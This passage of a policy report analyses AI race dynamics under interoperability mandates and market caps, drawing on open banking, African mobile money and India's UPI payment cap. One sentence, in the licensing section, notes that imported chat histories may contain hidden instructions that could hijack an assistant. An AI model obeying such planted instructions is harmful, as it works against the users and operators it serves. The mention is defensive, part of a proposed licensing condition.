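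Which of the two applies depends on whether customers would come back. If they leave again as soon as a rival catches up, a seven-week lead earns little more than seven weeks of extra revenue. If they stay with the developer that led at the decisive moment, perhaps because its AI does their work better in a way rivals can't copy, easy switching makes leading at that moment more valuable. A mandate therefore needs to bind the winner after the race, because a developer that expects to escape the duty once it is far enough ahead has a strong reason to get there quickly.

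Portability could also change *B*, the business that a developer keeps whoever wins, because part of it probably comes from customers who find it too much trouble to leave. Suppose a mandate frees customers worth half of *B* at each of three developers, and they all go to the winner. The prize rises from 3*B* to 4.5*B*, three-quarters of all value is now contested, and the hurdle goes from 8.25 to 12. The value of a lead would have to fall by a third to bring the hurdle back to 8.25. In Gan's own run with three-quarters of value contested, developers race as fast as they can and the risk is 81 per cent.

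This makes interoperability harder to judge than a cap, because it affects the hurdle in at least two ways, one of which could either raise or lower it. The two policies could also offset each other, since the formula multiplies κ by π. For example, a mandate that doubled the value of a lead would cancel the effect of a cap that halved the contested share.

### Sharing every finding

The deepest form of interoperability would require every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from one shared frontier, and in Gan's model this slows them to the pace of the common rule, even though nobody limits their speed.

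This is because extra research no longer puts a developer ahead. Everyone finishes sooner, so the developer's chance of winning stays at 1/*N* and the contest drops out of the formula. The developer's disregard for others drops out too. When one of *N* developers does a little more research, the shared arrival date and the total hazard each move by one *N*th as much as they would if all of them did. The two fractions cancel, so the developer compares the whole of *V* with *r*, exactly as the industry would, and the hurdle falls to 0.25 per cent a month.

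The AI Futures Project uses a similar idea to discourage companies from labelling capability research as safety research. It suggests making companies use perhaps 25 per cent of their computing power for safety research, but expects regulators to struggle to tell the two apart. Companies would therefore have to publish whatever they did with that computing power, so one that used it for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The project would start at 5 per cent to see how this worked. It worries that companies would keep their best code out of these experiments to avoid giving it away, which would make the safety research less useful.

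*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion ten years earlier. Bostrom argued that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time that advanced AI arrives, until no developer could win while using a safety method that caused any delay. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. The two conclusions are compatible if developers share most of what they know but still build their own systems, because they would then be level near the end of the race, with a prize still to be won. Gan's result requires developers to share everything until the end.

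Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this, the first of which is delay. A developer that publishes its findings three months late has a three-month head start, so part of the contest returns. Even instant publication might not remove the head start entirely because, as Bostrom points out, copying an idea takes time and effort, and until others have done so, only its originator can use it.

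Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again, and they are unlikely to start sharing it voluntarily. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which each developer cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. In the simplest case, a developer releases its AI model only if outside programmers would improve it by more than the release would help that rival. If outsiders would improve the AI model by two points and the rival would gain three, the developer keeps it closed. A developer far behind has more to gain from openness, because its release teaches the leaders little. Developers that are behind should therefore do most of the voluntary sharing, while the research that determines the pace stays secret. A duty to share would have to bind the leaders, who would lose the most from it.

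The third shortfall is that foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign developer six months behind the leader that advances partly by its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's. In the main scenario, absorption supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress, a figure that follows from assuming it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, doubling the rate of absorption would cut the 12 months to about eight.

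Compulsory publication would presumably raise that rate. It could end the race among domestic developers while creating one with a foreign developer that publishes nothing. Gan suggests that sharing only among domestic developers would require limiting foreign access. That would be difficult if several companies shared all their research, because a thief could steal all of it by breaking into just one of them.

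### Whether each developer adds its own danger

In the models discussed so far, an extra developer makes the race more dangerous only by making everyone go faster. Polborn's model and Gan's main scenario both assume that several equally cautious developers are together no more dangerous than one. That assumption is doubtful if their systems can fail independently.

To test this, Gan gives each developer a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the total for three. The hurdle becomes

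3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

Impatience and disregard for others now contribute the same amount however many developers there are. The last term rises with *N* at first, then falls, because each additional developer brings its own business, which reduces the contested share of the total. With a prize of 3*B*, the hurdle is 7.5 for two developers, 8.25 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Once there are three developers, each one goes more slowly as others join.

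Gan reports that total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five. Solving the equations gives a total risk of roughly 56 per cent for two developers, 75 for three, 83 for four and 87 for five, even though each of the five spends only about 35 per cent of its computing power on capability research. A regulator who watched only the speed of individual companies could wrongly conclude that a crowded market was safer.

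The result for a cap hardly changes. If the cap halves the prize, makes developers share it and brings in a fourth developer, total risk is again a little under 60 per cent. The four developers move more slowly than before, but there is one more that could go wrong.

Loury (1979) found a similar result in patent races. When more firms compete for an innovation, each spends less on it, but the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Gan's arrival dates don't depend on chance, so when five developers each slow down, they also finish later, after about 20 months instead of 18. If chance breakthroughs matter in AI, the extra developers could make the first arrival sooner as well as raise the risk.

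All of Gan's developers start level and keep to one speed, so each newcomer is as threatening as the incumbents. Real developers can see who is ahead and adjust, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes models in which firms compete hardest when they are level. A firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can carry on as if it were alone, so new competitors that start far behind should not affect the leader's pace. This result is less reliable when luck plays a part, and in some simulations the laggard spends more than the leader to catch up.

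If the AI race works like the first kind of model, the formula overstates the harm from a cap that keeps a distant fourth developer in business. It understates the harm from a duty to share model weights, which could let that developer catch up with the leader while leaving the prize in place.

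## What open banking and mobile-money rules did to competition and investment

Models can show how a race changes when a policy adds developers or shrinks the prize, but not how many companies a mandate would attract in practice or what incumbents would stop funding once their margins fell. Finance offers some evidence on both. Open banking rules make banks share customer data, and often payment access, with licensed third parties at the customer's request. In Africa, many mobile-money companies, which let people hold and send money by phone, have connected their systems so customers can pay one another across networks.

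### How open banking works

Suppose a customer with accounts at three banks wants a budgeting app to show all her spending in one place. She chooses her first bank in the app, which sends her to that bank's login page. The bank checks who she is and asks which accounts she wants to share. If she agrees, it gives the app a digital key that works only for those accounts and only until she cancels it. The app uses the key to request her data through the bank's API and never sees her password. Nearly all open banking regimes also let an app start a payment from her account, so a shop can be paid directly, without a card.

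Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must normally check two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. If money leaves her account through a third party without her permission, her bank refunds her first, so she doesn't have to work out which company failed. The bank then recovers the money from the third party if that firm was at fault. Third parties must carry insurance or a similar guarantee to cover such claims.

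Before open banking, apps often relied on screen scraping, in which the customer gave the app her password and its software logged in as her. This was insecure and often failed. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, cite a median success rate of 44 per cent for one large data collector's connections to Canadian banks in mid-2023. They think banks were reluctant to share data voluntarily because it would cost them monopoly profits. By October 2021, 80 of the 168 countries they examined had begun work on open banking, and 49 had adopted their main policies. Of the governments that had settled the details, 88 per cent required banks to share data, but only 18 per cent required the new firms to share theirs in return.

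### Britain, Europe and the American dispute over fees

In 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the country's nine biggest banks to let personal and business customers share their account data with authorised third parties, free of charge, by 2018. Open Banking Limited's *Open banking in 2025* reports 16.5 million user connections in December 2025, 36 per cent more than a year earlier. Someone who connects accounts at three banks is counted three times, so the number of people is smaller. The financial regulator, the FCA, reports more than 16 million "active users", but that is probably the same count.

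In June 2026, the system handled a record 2.81 billion API calls and 40 million payments, according to Open Banking Limited. Based on the December count of connections, that is about 170 calls per connection but only two or three payments. Most of the traffic is probably software checking balances in the background.

A shared standard also needs somebody to run it. A new body is due to replace Open Banking Limited, and the regulator, the FCA, discussed its design in *FS25/4* in August 2025. That December, the FCA expected legislation in 2026 that would let it set open banking rules. But in May 2026, nine years after the order, the UK had not settled who would maintain the standard, and the *Joint industry letter on the Future Entity* was still asking for a timetable.

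The EU's rules apply to banks of every size but cover only payment accounts. The EU will replace PSD2 with a directive on licensing and supervision, PSD3, and a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) dates the final texts to 23 April 2026. On 8 June, Open Banking Tracker's *PSD3 & PSR for Developers* listed the package as agreed but not yet adopted, with the final vote expected in the second half of the year and most of the rules expected to apply from about 2028.

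The new regulation will make every bank run a dedicated interface for third parties and will ban screen scraping. According to a summary by Binar, it also lists obstacles that banks may not create, such as extra registration steps or unnecessary identity checks. A bank can comply with a duty to connect and still make connecting so tedious that customers give up. An AI provider could do the same by exporting chat histories in a format that rivals struggle to read.

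In the United States, the main argument is about what banks may charge for access to customer data. A 2010 law gave customers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule that put it into practice until 2024. That rule forbids banks to charge third parties for access. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs (financial technology companies) to sue, depending on what fees the new rule allows.

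Banks have to recover the cost of building and running the interfaces, but a high fee can undo a mandate. At the UK's volume of traffic, a tenth of a penny per call would cost apps about 17 pence a month for each connection. A penny per call would cost £1.70, which a free budgeting app probably couldn't afford. Babina and colleagues expect a bank that sets its own price to charge too much, because it is the only source of its customers' data. A law that required an AI provider to open its interfaces without regulating the price would also let the provider overcharge.

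### Who entered and what happened to the banks

Open banking attracted investment. Babina and colleagues compared venture capital in 21 countries from 2011 to 2021, using differences in when governments adopted open banking policies to estimate their effect. After adoption, the number of deals for fintech start-ups rose by about 36 per cent and the money invested by about 139 per cent, allowing for changes in other venture investment. For the median country, that means seven more deals and $125 million more a year. The increase came from policies that required banks to share data. Fintech investment had not been rising faster in those countries beforehand, and the policies did not raise investment in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which make little use of bank data.

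The 21 countries represent fewer than 21 separate policy changes because eleven of them, not counting the UK, follow the same directive, PSD2. Babina and colleagues weight all the countries under that directive as a single observation. Every country in the sample already had an active venture capital industry. Venture capital also reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from what customers later buy.

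The best evidence on customers comes from a related British scheme for small firms. It required the nine largest banks to share the account data of firms with annual sales below £25 million with other lenders, if the firm agreed. Babina and colleagues compared firms on either side of that limit, before and after sharing began in 2017. Eligible firms became 1.36 percentage points more likely to start borrowing from a new lender in a given year, compared with an average likelihood of 5.3 per cent.

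The increase occurred only among customers of the nine banks and went mainly to non-bank lenders. Firms that borrowed from these new lenders also paid less interest afterwards. Firms with no earlier loans had no measurable gains, perhaps because their data did not make them look like good borrowers.

Consumer take-up was modest at first. In a February 2020 survey, 8.6 per cent of those who knew whether they used such services had used open banking for advice, for example through a budgeting app, and 5.5 per cent had used it for credit. The credit users were more likely to have credit cards and personal loans, but no more likely to have student loans, for which British lenders don't check creditworthiness. This pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison of small firms, because people who wanted to borrow may have been keener to sign up.

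None of this measures whether the large banks lost market share. Babina and colleagues built an economic model from their results in which banks do less business, outsiders do more and banks' profits fall, but they calculated these effects rather than observing them. In the evidence they observed, new firms seem to be offering services that depend on the banks more than replacing them. Customers need a bank account to use open banking, and the most common use in the survey was for apps that display or manage money held elsewhere. Babina and colleagues note that fintechs have won a large share of arranging and servicing loans but have been slower to replace banks in assessing borrowers and lending from their own funds.

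If AI followed this pattern, portability and common interfaces would add few developers to the race. They would also do little to spread control of the technology, because the same few developers would still supply the models.

### When shared data makes a challenger too strong

Sharing data can also weaken competition. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) models a bank and a fintech that each test a borrower's creditworthiness before deciding whether to offer a loan. A lender that wins a customer may have done so because its rival saw something bad and declined. This problem, which economists call the winner's curse, is worse for the lender with the less accurate test.

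Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants will repay and 100 won't. Both lenders' tests pass every good applicant, and the weaker lender's test catches half of the bad ones. The lenders split the applicants they both accept equally. If the other lender's test independently catches half of the bad ones too, 7.7 per cent of the weaker lender's customers will default. If it catches 90 per cent, the figure rises to 9.5 per cent, because nearly all the bad applicants who pass the weaker lender's test now borrow from it. The weaker lender responds by making fewer offers, and the stronger one can charge more.

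Before open banking, a bank can judge borrowers' creditworthiness better than a fintech lender because it has their data. Sharing that data narrows the gap and increases competition, unless the fintech has much better software. In that case, the data can put the fintech far ahead and give it more market power than the bank had. Every borrower may then be worse off, even though each can choose whether to share. Good borrowers who share their data pay more because competition is weaker, while lenders suspect that those who refuse are bad credit risks.

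Babina and colleagues' model gives a more favorable result: with privacy preferences like those in the UK, every group of customers gains. This is partly because so many people refuse to share data for privacy reasons that a refusal is weak evidence about a customer's finances. The other main difference is that new fintechs can keep entering until it stops being profitable, whereas He and colleagues' main model has only one fintech. He and colleagues accept that the harm to all borrowers disappears if there are several fintechs of similar ability.

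They also find that sharing is most likely to hurt borrowers when a bank would willingly sell its data. This is probably because the bank and the buyer would agree to a sale only if it raised their combined profits, which happens when competition weakens. So an American rule that left access to private bargaining could produce too little sharing overall, and the sharing that did occur could be the kind most likely to hurt borrowers.

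An AI regulator would face a similar problem if a mandate required a small developer to share its customer histories with Google. Google already has many of the same people's emails and searches, so the mandate might strengthen the company best placed to exploit the data. A reciprocal duty would reduce that risk by giving the smaller developer access to Google's data too, but few open banking regimes have one.

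### Cheaper transfers and fewer phone towers

Mobile money is the closest measured case in which interoperability reduced a costly investment that many people share. *The Impact of Mobile Money Interoperability on Financial Inclusion* (2024) reports that about half of the 100 countries with mobile money have some interoperability, but that there is little evidence on its effects. *Mobile Money, Interoperability, and Financial Inclusion* (Brunnermeier, Limodio and Spadavecchia, 2023) provides some from Africa. Phone companies there usually own the mobile-money services, which work only where their owners have a signal, so profits from transfers give the companies a reason to build towers.

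In their model, a phone company chooses the share *m* of all locations where it puts up towers. A customer values the service at τ + β*m*, because a larger network reaches more people. The parameter η measures how quickly towers become more expensive as the company moves into harder places. A monopolist charges everything the service is worth to customers and builds

*m* = τ/(η − 2β).

Interoperability lets customers keep their phone company but use another firm's money service, which charges θ. If switching costs them *s*, the phone company can charge no more than θ + *s*, and it builds

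*m* = (θ + *s*)/η.

If τ is 1, β is 0.5 and η is 3, a phone company with a monopoly charges 1.25 and reaches half of all locations. If a rival charges 0.6 and switching costs 0.2, the company's fee falls to 0.8 and its reach to 27 per cent. Halving the switching cost lowers the fee to 0.7 and the reach to 23 per cent, so the company builds less when customers can leave more easily.

To test this, Brunnermeier and colleagues collected the fees of 129 operators in 42 countries, mostly from archived copies of company websites. By 2021, 58 operators in 20 countries had introduced interoperability at different times. The researchers estimated how outcomes changed after interoperability began, relative to changes among operators and districts it had not yet reached.

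| Outcome | Change after interoperability |
|---|---|
| Fee for transfers within a network | −0.3 percentage points |
| Fee for transfers between networks | −1.3 percentage points |
| Operator's towers | −12% |
| Operator's revenue | −29% |
| Share of the population an operator covers | −18% |
| Share of a district's area with any signal | −5 percentage points |
| Number of operators active in a district | −19% |

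Fees fell, mainly for the smallest payments, but the size of the fall is less clear. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the two cuts as 20 and 35 per cent of the mean, which implies starting fees of about 1.5 and 3.7 per cent. But they report average fees of 4 and 10 per cent for the whole sample. The operators that connected may have charged less to begin with. Measured against the sample averages, the cuts are only about 8 and 13 per cent.

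The fall in revenue is harder to explain. Mobile money brought in between 8 and 38 per cent of revenue at the companies whose accounts the researchers examined. Even at the top of that range, cutting every fee by 35 per cent would reduce total revenue by about 13 per cent if people made as many transfers as before. Prices for calls, texts and data did not change significantly. The companies would also have lost some of that business when they lost coverage, but something else may have reduced their revenue in the same years.

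The figure for population coverage comes from a variable with only 210 observations, compared with about 3,000 for revenue. The district results are better supported because they use maps of phone signals in more than 47,000 districts over 12 years. Coverage did not decline before interoperability, but it fell by about 5 percentage points after one year and by up to 10 the year after. Rural districts lost 2.4 points more than urban ones. The losses are smaller when districts are weighted by population, because thinly populated places lost the most.

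Some operators connected voluntarily, perhaps because of changes in their own markets that also affected their investment. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore repeated the operator-level analysis using only variation from national policies, and the results were similar. However, twenty countries is a small sample, and governments did not set the dates of these policies at random. The evidence that coverage fell is fairly convincing, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

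The gains and losses from interoperability often fell on different people. *Interoperability in Tanzania* estimates that households value being able to pay across networks, and that wealthier, better-educated and urban households value it most. Brunnermeier and colleagues find fewer mobile-money users, agents and transactions in countries that introduced interoperability, although some of their estimates are imprecise.

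A mobile company can cut spending quickly by switching off towers as well as by not building them. Many African towers run on diesel generators in places with poor roads, and energy can make up 40 per cent of a network's running costs. Frontier AI is similar in that a developer has to keep paying for new models to stay at the frontier, even though the cost of a finished model is sunk.

Richer countries provide some related evidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite Ferrari, Verboven and Degryse (2010), who found that Belgian banks installed too few cash machines because they could not charge other banks' customers extra. They also cite research showing that more concentrated phone markets across the OECD had higher prices and more investment.

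Phone companies cut back most in the places that were most expensive to serve. AI developers with thinner margins would presumably also cut whatever earned them least. If they cut the next training run, an interoperability mandate would slow the race. But a better model attracts customers, whereas much safety work protects people who will never pay the developer, so developers could easily cut safety work first. The African data don't show which they would choose, because customers would not notice a missing safety test the way they notice a missing signal.

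Rural coverage fell less in countries that subsidised rural phone networks. Combining interoperability with such a subsidy could lower fees while losing less of the network. For AI, a government could pay for safety research with public money when it opened the market, or it could legally require developers to fund a minimum amount from their smaller profits.

### Access only for supervised firms

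Under open banking, a firm needs authorisation before it can access bank accounts, and a regulator supervises it afterwards. PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026) explains that PSD3 will cover authorisation, financial supervision and the protection of customers' money if a payment firm becomes insolvent. One licence will be valid across the European Economic Area. Under the new regulation, third parties must identify themselves to the bank and take only the data they need for their service. A firm that loses its licence no longer has the right to access accounts at any bank.

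Reliable figures for fraud through open banking alone are hard to find, so it is unclear how well these conditions work. EU lawmakers added several new duties because they were worried about payment fraud in general. Providers will have to monitor transactions more closely, in real time for instant transfers, and Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that a failure to monitor can affect who pays for a refund. Clifford Chance also lists fraud information sharing and a free check on the payee for all credit transfers. These duties apply well beyond open banking, so letting third parties in accounts for only part of their cost.

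No equivalent licence appears to exist yet for AI companies that receive access to a rival's systems. Its requirements should depend on the kind of access. A company that imports customers' chat histories would need to keep them secure, use them only as each customer had agreed, delete them on request and carry insurance against leaks. Chat histories can reveal more than a bank statement, including details about people who never agreed to share anything. The company would also have to screen imported files for hidden instructions that could hijack its assistant.

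A company that connects to another developer's model would need to identify its customers, so that someone banned for trying to build a weapon could not return through a reseller. Both companies would have to keep records that let a regulator work out which one had failed. Otherwise each could blame the other, as a bank and a payment app could if the law did not say who refunds the customer first.

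Sharing model weights would require far stricter conditions, including security that can withstand skilled thieves, tests for dangerous abilities and a plan for responding to misuse. The most useful feature of open banking is that a bank can cancel a digital key in seconds. A licence to share weights would still lack that feature, because no regulator can be sure of recovering every copy. Almost all the protection would therefore have to come from checks made before the transfer.

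Insurance would not fill that gap. A payment firm's insurer can use past fraud to estimate the largest likely claim, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe, just as nobody could post the bond in Tan's model. A licence could make companies answer for leaked data and ordinary misuse, but the worst risks would still need direct regulation.

Licensing could nevertheless change how a mandate affects the race. If a lagging developer had to pass safety tests before it could connect to the leader's products or receive data about the leader's customers, it would have to invest in safety to catch up. Payment licensing does not have this effect, because regulators check whether a firm can look after money and data, not whether it is developing its next product too fast. An AI regulator would have to add conditions on testing and release. It would also have to apply them to the leader, which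 could otherwise rush while its challengers waited for approval.

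## What India's 30 per cent cap on payment apps achieved

India has adopted both policies for payment apps. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), its shared system for instant payments, lets any payment app send money to any connected bank account. Two apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, nevertheless came to handle more than four-fifths of UPI payments. In November 2020, the system's operator announced that no outside company's app could handle more than 30 per cent. Six years later, it has not enforced the limit against either app, and both are still above it, though smaller apps have taken some of their business.

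### A payment system open to any app

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit company regulated by the central bank, runs UPI. To pay for a 20-rupee cup of tea with PhonePe, a customer scans the seller's code and enters her PIN. PhonePe sends the request to NPCI through a partner bank, and NPCI has her bank debit 20 rupees and the seller's bank credit them. The seller can use Google Pay, Paytm or his own bank's app. Neither app holds the money, so a customer can change apps by installing another one and linking it to the same bank account.

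UPI includes more than 600 banks and 200 apps, according to *Growing Retail Digital Payments* (Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study that uses data on all UPI transactions. UPI handled 25.47 billion payments in October 2026, or about 820 million a day (IANS, *UPI transactions surge 16 pc to Rs 31.53 lakh crore in October*, 2026). That was 23 per cent more than a year earlier.

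### What openness achieved

UPI's openness made it easier for new apps to enter. In August 2017, a year after UPI launched nationwide, 45 per cent of payers used the same app. A new app entered that September and spent 2018 attracting customers, who could use it to pay shops that had not signed up with it. In a closed system, where both sides need the same app, it would have had to win over shops and their customers at the same time. The app began to sign up shops in mid-2019 and had a substantial share of them by 2023.

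Apps also became more reliable. The three largest cut their failure rates sharply while their traffic grew. When the share of an app's payments that failed fell by one percentage point, the value of the payments it handled was about 4 per cent higher in the next quarter, after adjusting for national growth and the app's usual size.

The best evidence that openness increased the use of digital payments comes from a closed payment network that joined UPI after the central bank ordered interoperability. Copestake and colleagues compared districts where the network had been popular with districts where it had not, because joining UPI created more new connections in the first group. Over the next year, digital payments to shops rose by 8 rupees per person per month more in the districts where the network had been popular, a difference equal to over 80 per cent of their previous level. *Integrating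 Fragmented Networks* (Copestake, Kirti and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, uses a model to estimate that connecting the networks raised total digital payments by more than half within a year.

Mobile money in Africa had the opposite result, probably because transfer fees there had helped to pay for phone towers. Indian apps relied on bank accounts, identity checks and mobile networks that others had already paid for, so cheaper payments did not threaten that infrastructure.

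### Why two apps came to dominate

NPCI's own app, BHIM, had an early lead but did not keep it. It accounted for more than half the value of UPI payments soon after its launch in late 2016. By August 2022, it had 0.4 per cent of transactions, according to Outlook India.

The apps that overtook it had more features and more money for promotion. Money9's *PhonePe, Google Pay may soon end offering sops to customers* (2021) describes how the two apps gave customers cash rewards for making payments. Openness makes such offers more effective, because a customer can accept one without persuading anyone else to switch apps. It also lets a rival win that customer back with a better offer, so the advantage goes to whoever can afford to keep paying.

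Habit and local custom then helped the leaders keep their customers. Copestake and colleagues find that payer and payee use the same app in half of UPI payments, although nothing requires them to. At the leaders' 2024 market shares, the figure would be under 40 per cent if people chose their apps independently and used them equally for paying and receiving. The two largest apps have also become stronger in different regions. People may copy their neighbours, or shops may display one app's branding so prominently that customers think they need it. Some apps gave shops codes that no other app could read, until the central bank banned such codes.

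Challengers also had little income to fund a response. For more than six years, UPI payments were free for both shops and customers, so apps had to earn money by selling loans, insurance and other services. Inc42 argues that this favoured Google and Walmart, which could afford to run a payment app without fees. Customers with a loan or insurance policy through one app also have a reason to stay with it, even if another app makes payments more reliably. But the lack of fees explains why later challengers stayed small better than it explains how the leaders got ahead, because the challenger that entered in 2017 had built a substantial share by 2018, before payments became free.

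China also has two dominant payment apps, Alipay and WeChat Pay, but they run on closed private networks, according to Pekingnology's *China, India, and the Contested Politics of Payments*. In India, interoperability removed one cause of concentration, the need to use the same app as everyone else, but promotion, bundled services and ample funding were still enough to produce two dominant firms.

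### How the cap is supposed to work

NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) bar any app from initiating more than 30 per cent of all UPI payments over the previous three months, on a rolling basis. The rule took effect on 1 January 2021, but apps already above the limit had two years to comply. NPCI said it was addressing risks to the system but did not explain why it chose 30 per cent.

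NPCI set out the details in March 2021 in its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021). An app gets a warning when its share reaches 25 per cent. Above 27 per cent, it gets a second warning and must show what it is doing to comply. Above 30 per cent, it must stop signing up new customers, but existing customers can keep paying as before, even if they change phones. NPCI can grant exemptions of up to six months, during which the app may accept up to half of the people who apply.

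The procedure includes a sample message that apologises to people an app turns away and tells them they will have to "wait a while".

NPCI's counting rules leave several gaps. NPCI counts each payment toward the payer's app, so an app above the limit can still sign up shops to receive money. Banks' own apps are exempt, though NPCI may include them later. The limit also applies to each app rather than to each owner. Walmart controls PhonePe and has a majority stake in Flipkart, whose app super.money is one of the challengers. Customers who moved from PhonePe to super.money would therefore help PhonePe comply while staying with a Walmart company.

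NPCI expected an app's share to fall "naturally" once the app stopped accepting new customers. The speed of the fall depends on how fast existing customers' payments grow. If the whole market grew by 23 per cent a year and payments by PhonePe's existing customers stayed flat, its share would take about two years to fall from 45.1 to 30 per cent. If their payments grew by 11 per cent a year, it would take nearly four. Google Pay would reach 30 per cent in about four months in the first case and seven in the second. It could then reopen to new customers, but people PhonePe was still turning away might push it back over the limit.

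A ban on sign-ups therefore works best while most customers have yet to join. In 2021, NPCI thought the number of UPI users could grow fivefold within three to five years. If an app with 45 per cent of users had accepted no new ones during that growth, its share would have fallen to 9 per cent. In a mature market, the same ban could take years to have much effect.

### Three deadlines

NPCI has already postponed compliance twice. In December 2022, weeks before the first deadline, it gave the leading apps until the end of 2024. NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) said that other banks and companies needed to expand their reach for the market to achieve "overall market equilibrium". The cap was meant to help these challengers grow, but NPCI was waiting for them to grow before enforcing it.

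As the second deadline approached, NPCI extended it by two years, to 31 December 2026, citing "various factors", according to Finextra. Upadhyay reports in *NPCI lifts limit for WhatsApp Pay, extends UPI cap by 2 years* that NPCI also removed the 100-million-user limit it had imposed on WhatsApp Pay since 2022. So for two years NPCI had limited how many people a small challenger could sign up, while both leaders could sign up users without limit.

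By early December, NPCI had still not decided what to do about the third deadline, 31 December. According to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026), published on 30 November, it will probably postpone the cap again, though for less than two years. NPCI might also raise the limit, but a source suggested that PhonePe would resist even a 40 per cent cap.

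### How far the leaders have fallen

The leaders kept growing after the cap was announced. Outlook Business reports that their combined share rose from 80 per cent in 2021 to 86 per cent in May 2024 before it began to fall. Business Standard gives the shares for October 2024 and October 2026, and Payment Expert's *How India’s UPI market mirrors Europe’s duopoly challenges* (2025) gives those for September 2025. The last column is the sum of the squares of the two leaders' percentage shares. This is a common way to measure concentration, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

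| Month | PhonePe | Google Pay | Combined | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 47.7% | 37.4% | 85.1% | 3,670 |
| September 2025 | 45.6% | 34.8% | 80.4% | 3,290 |
| October 2026 | 45.1% | 31.9% | 77.0% | 3,050 |

The smaller apps would add well under 100 points to the last figure. If every app obeyed the cap, the highest possible score would be 2,800, with three apps at 30 per cent and one at 10. (Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.) Concentration therefore fell by more in two years without enforcement than the cap would now require. A 40 per cent cap would allow a score of 3,600, which is higher than the market's current score.

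PhonePe and Google Pay are still growing, and have lost market share only because the rest of the market is growing faster. PhonePe handled 9.81 billion payments in December 2025 and Google Pay 7.5 billion, according to Entrackr's *PhonePe hits 9.8 Bn UPI transactions in December; BHIM overtakes CRED*. Their October 2026 shares imply about 11.5 billion and 8.1 billion payments that month.

Much of that growth went to new apps. Outlook Business reports that Navi and super.money had a combined 5.5 per cent of payments by May 2026, about two years after they started. BHIM recovered to 1 per cent after NPCI invested in it, and WhatsApp Pay also grew. Entrackr's *August marks all-time high UPI transactions for PhonePe and Google Pay* suggests that the new apps were winning customers through discounts and promotions, a method that had also helped the leaders.

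The cap may have encouraged some of this. Investors could have backed Navi or super.money partly because they expected a ban on sign-ups at the leading apps to send customers to smaller ones, and the leaders might have grown even more without the cap. No similar market without a cap exists for comparison.

But the pattern of the decline does not suggest that the leaders were preparing for the deadline. PhonePe, which has much further to fall, lost 2.1 percentage points in the eleven months to September 2025 and only half a point in the next thirteen, when the deadline was closer. In 2021, analysts at Bernstein predicted that both leaders would have to cut customer rewards to get down to 30 per cent. Their shares rose instead, whether or not they cut rewards. At its average pace since October 2024, PhonePe would take more than eleven years to comply. Google Pay could reach 30 per cent in 2027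 without any enforcement.

### Whether a merchant fee would help the challengers

NPCI's decision now depends partly on a merchant discount rate (MDR), a fee that shops pay to accept a payment. In September 2026, India announced a charge of 0.4 per cent on payments above 2,000 rupees (about $21), starting on 15 October, according to VCCircle's *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026). Retailers objected, and VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reports that NPCI delayed the charge until after Diwali. The charge had still not begun at the end of November.

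Supporters say the fee would give smaller apps money to win customers. A person who knew of NPCI's discussions told Business Standard that the cap would have been an easier decision if the fee had already started. If small apps can't afford to serve the customers whom PhonePe and Google Pay turn away, a ban on sign-ups could leave those customers with worse service.

The amounts may be small. A shop would pay 20 rupees on a 5,000-rupee sale, and the customer's bank would get the largest share of the fee, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). Business Today's *The Rs 606 problem* (2026) adds that the fee would apply to very few purchases in India, since most are far below the threshold.

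PhonePe and Google Pay would also receive most of the apps' share. They handled about 80 per cent of UPI payments by value in August 2026, so they would receive about 80 rupees of every 100 paid to apps if the fee were proportional to payment value. Free Press Journal's *UPI MDR Return May Strengthen PhonePe, Google Pay & Paytm’s Merchant Dominance* reports that the three largest apps could negotiate better terms with banks because of their ties to shops. The founder of a smaller app feared that the largest apps would spend the extra money on cashback.

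When news of the delay came out, Paytm's shares fell by 5.5 per cent and those of MobiKwik, a much smaller company, fell by 7 per cent. Investors evidently thought the fee would be good for both companies, but the falls do not show whether either would gain on PhonePe and Google Pay. A fee makes each customer more valuable to every app, and the richest apps can spend the most to attract customers.

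The outcome might be different if NPCI introduced the fee and enforced the cap together. The leaders could still use their fee income to keep existing customers but not to sign up new ones, so the challengers could use theirs to win new customers without competing against the leaders. By waiting for the fee to help the challengers before enforcing the cap, NPCI risks letting the fee strengthen the leaders first.

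### American caps on banks and cable companies

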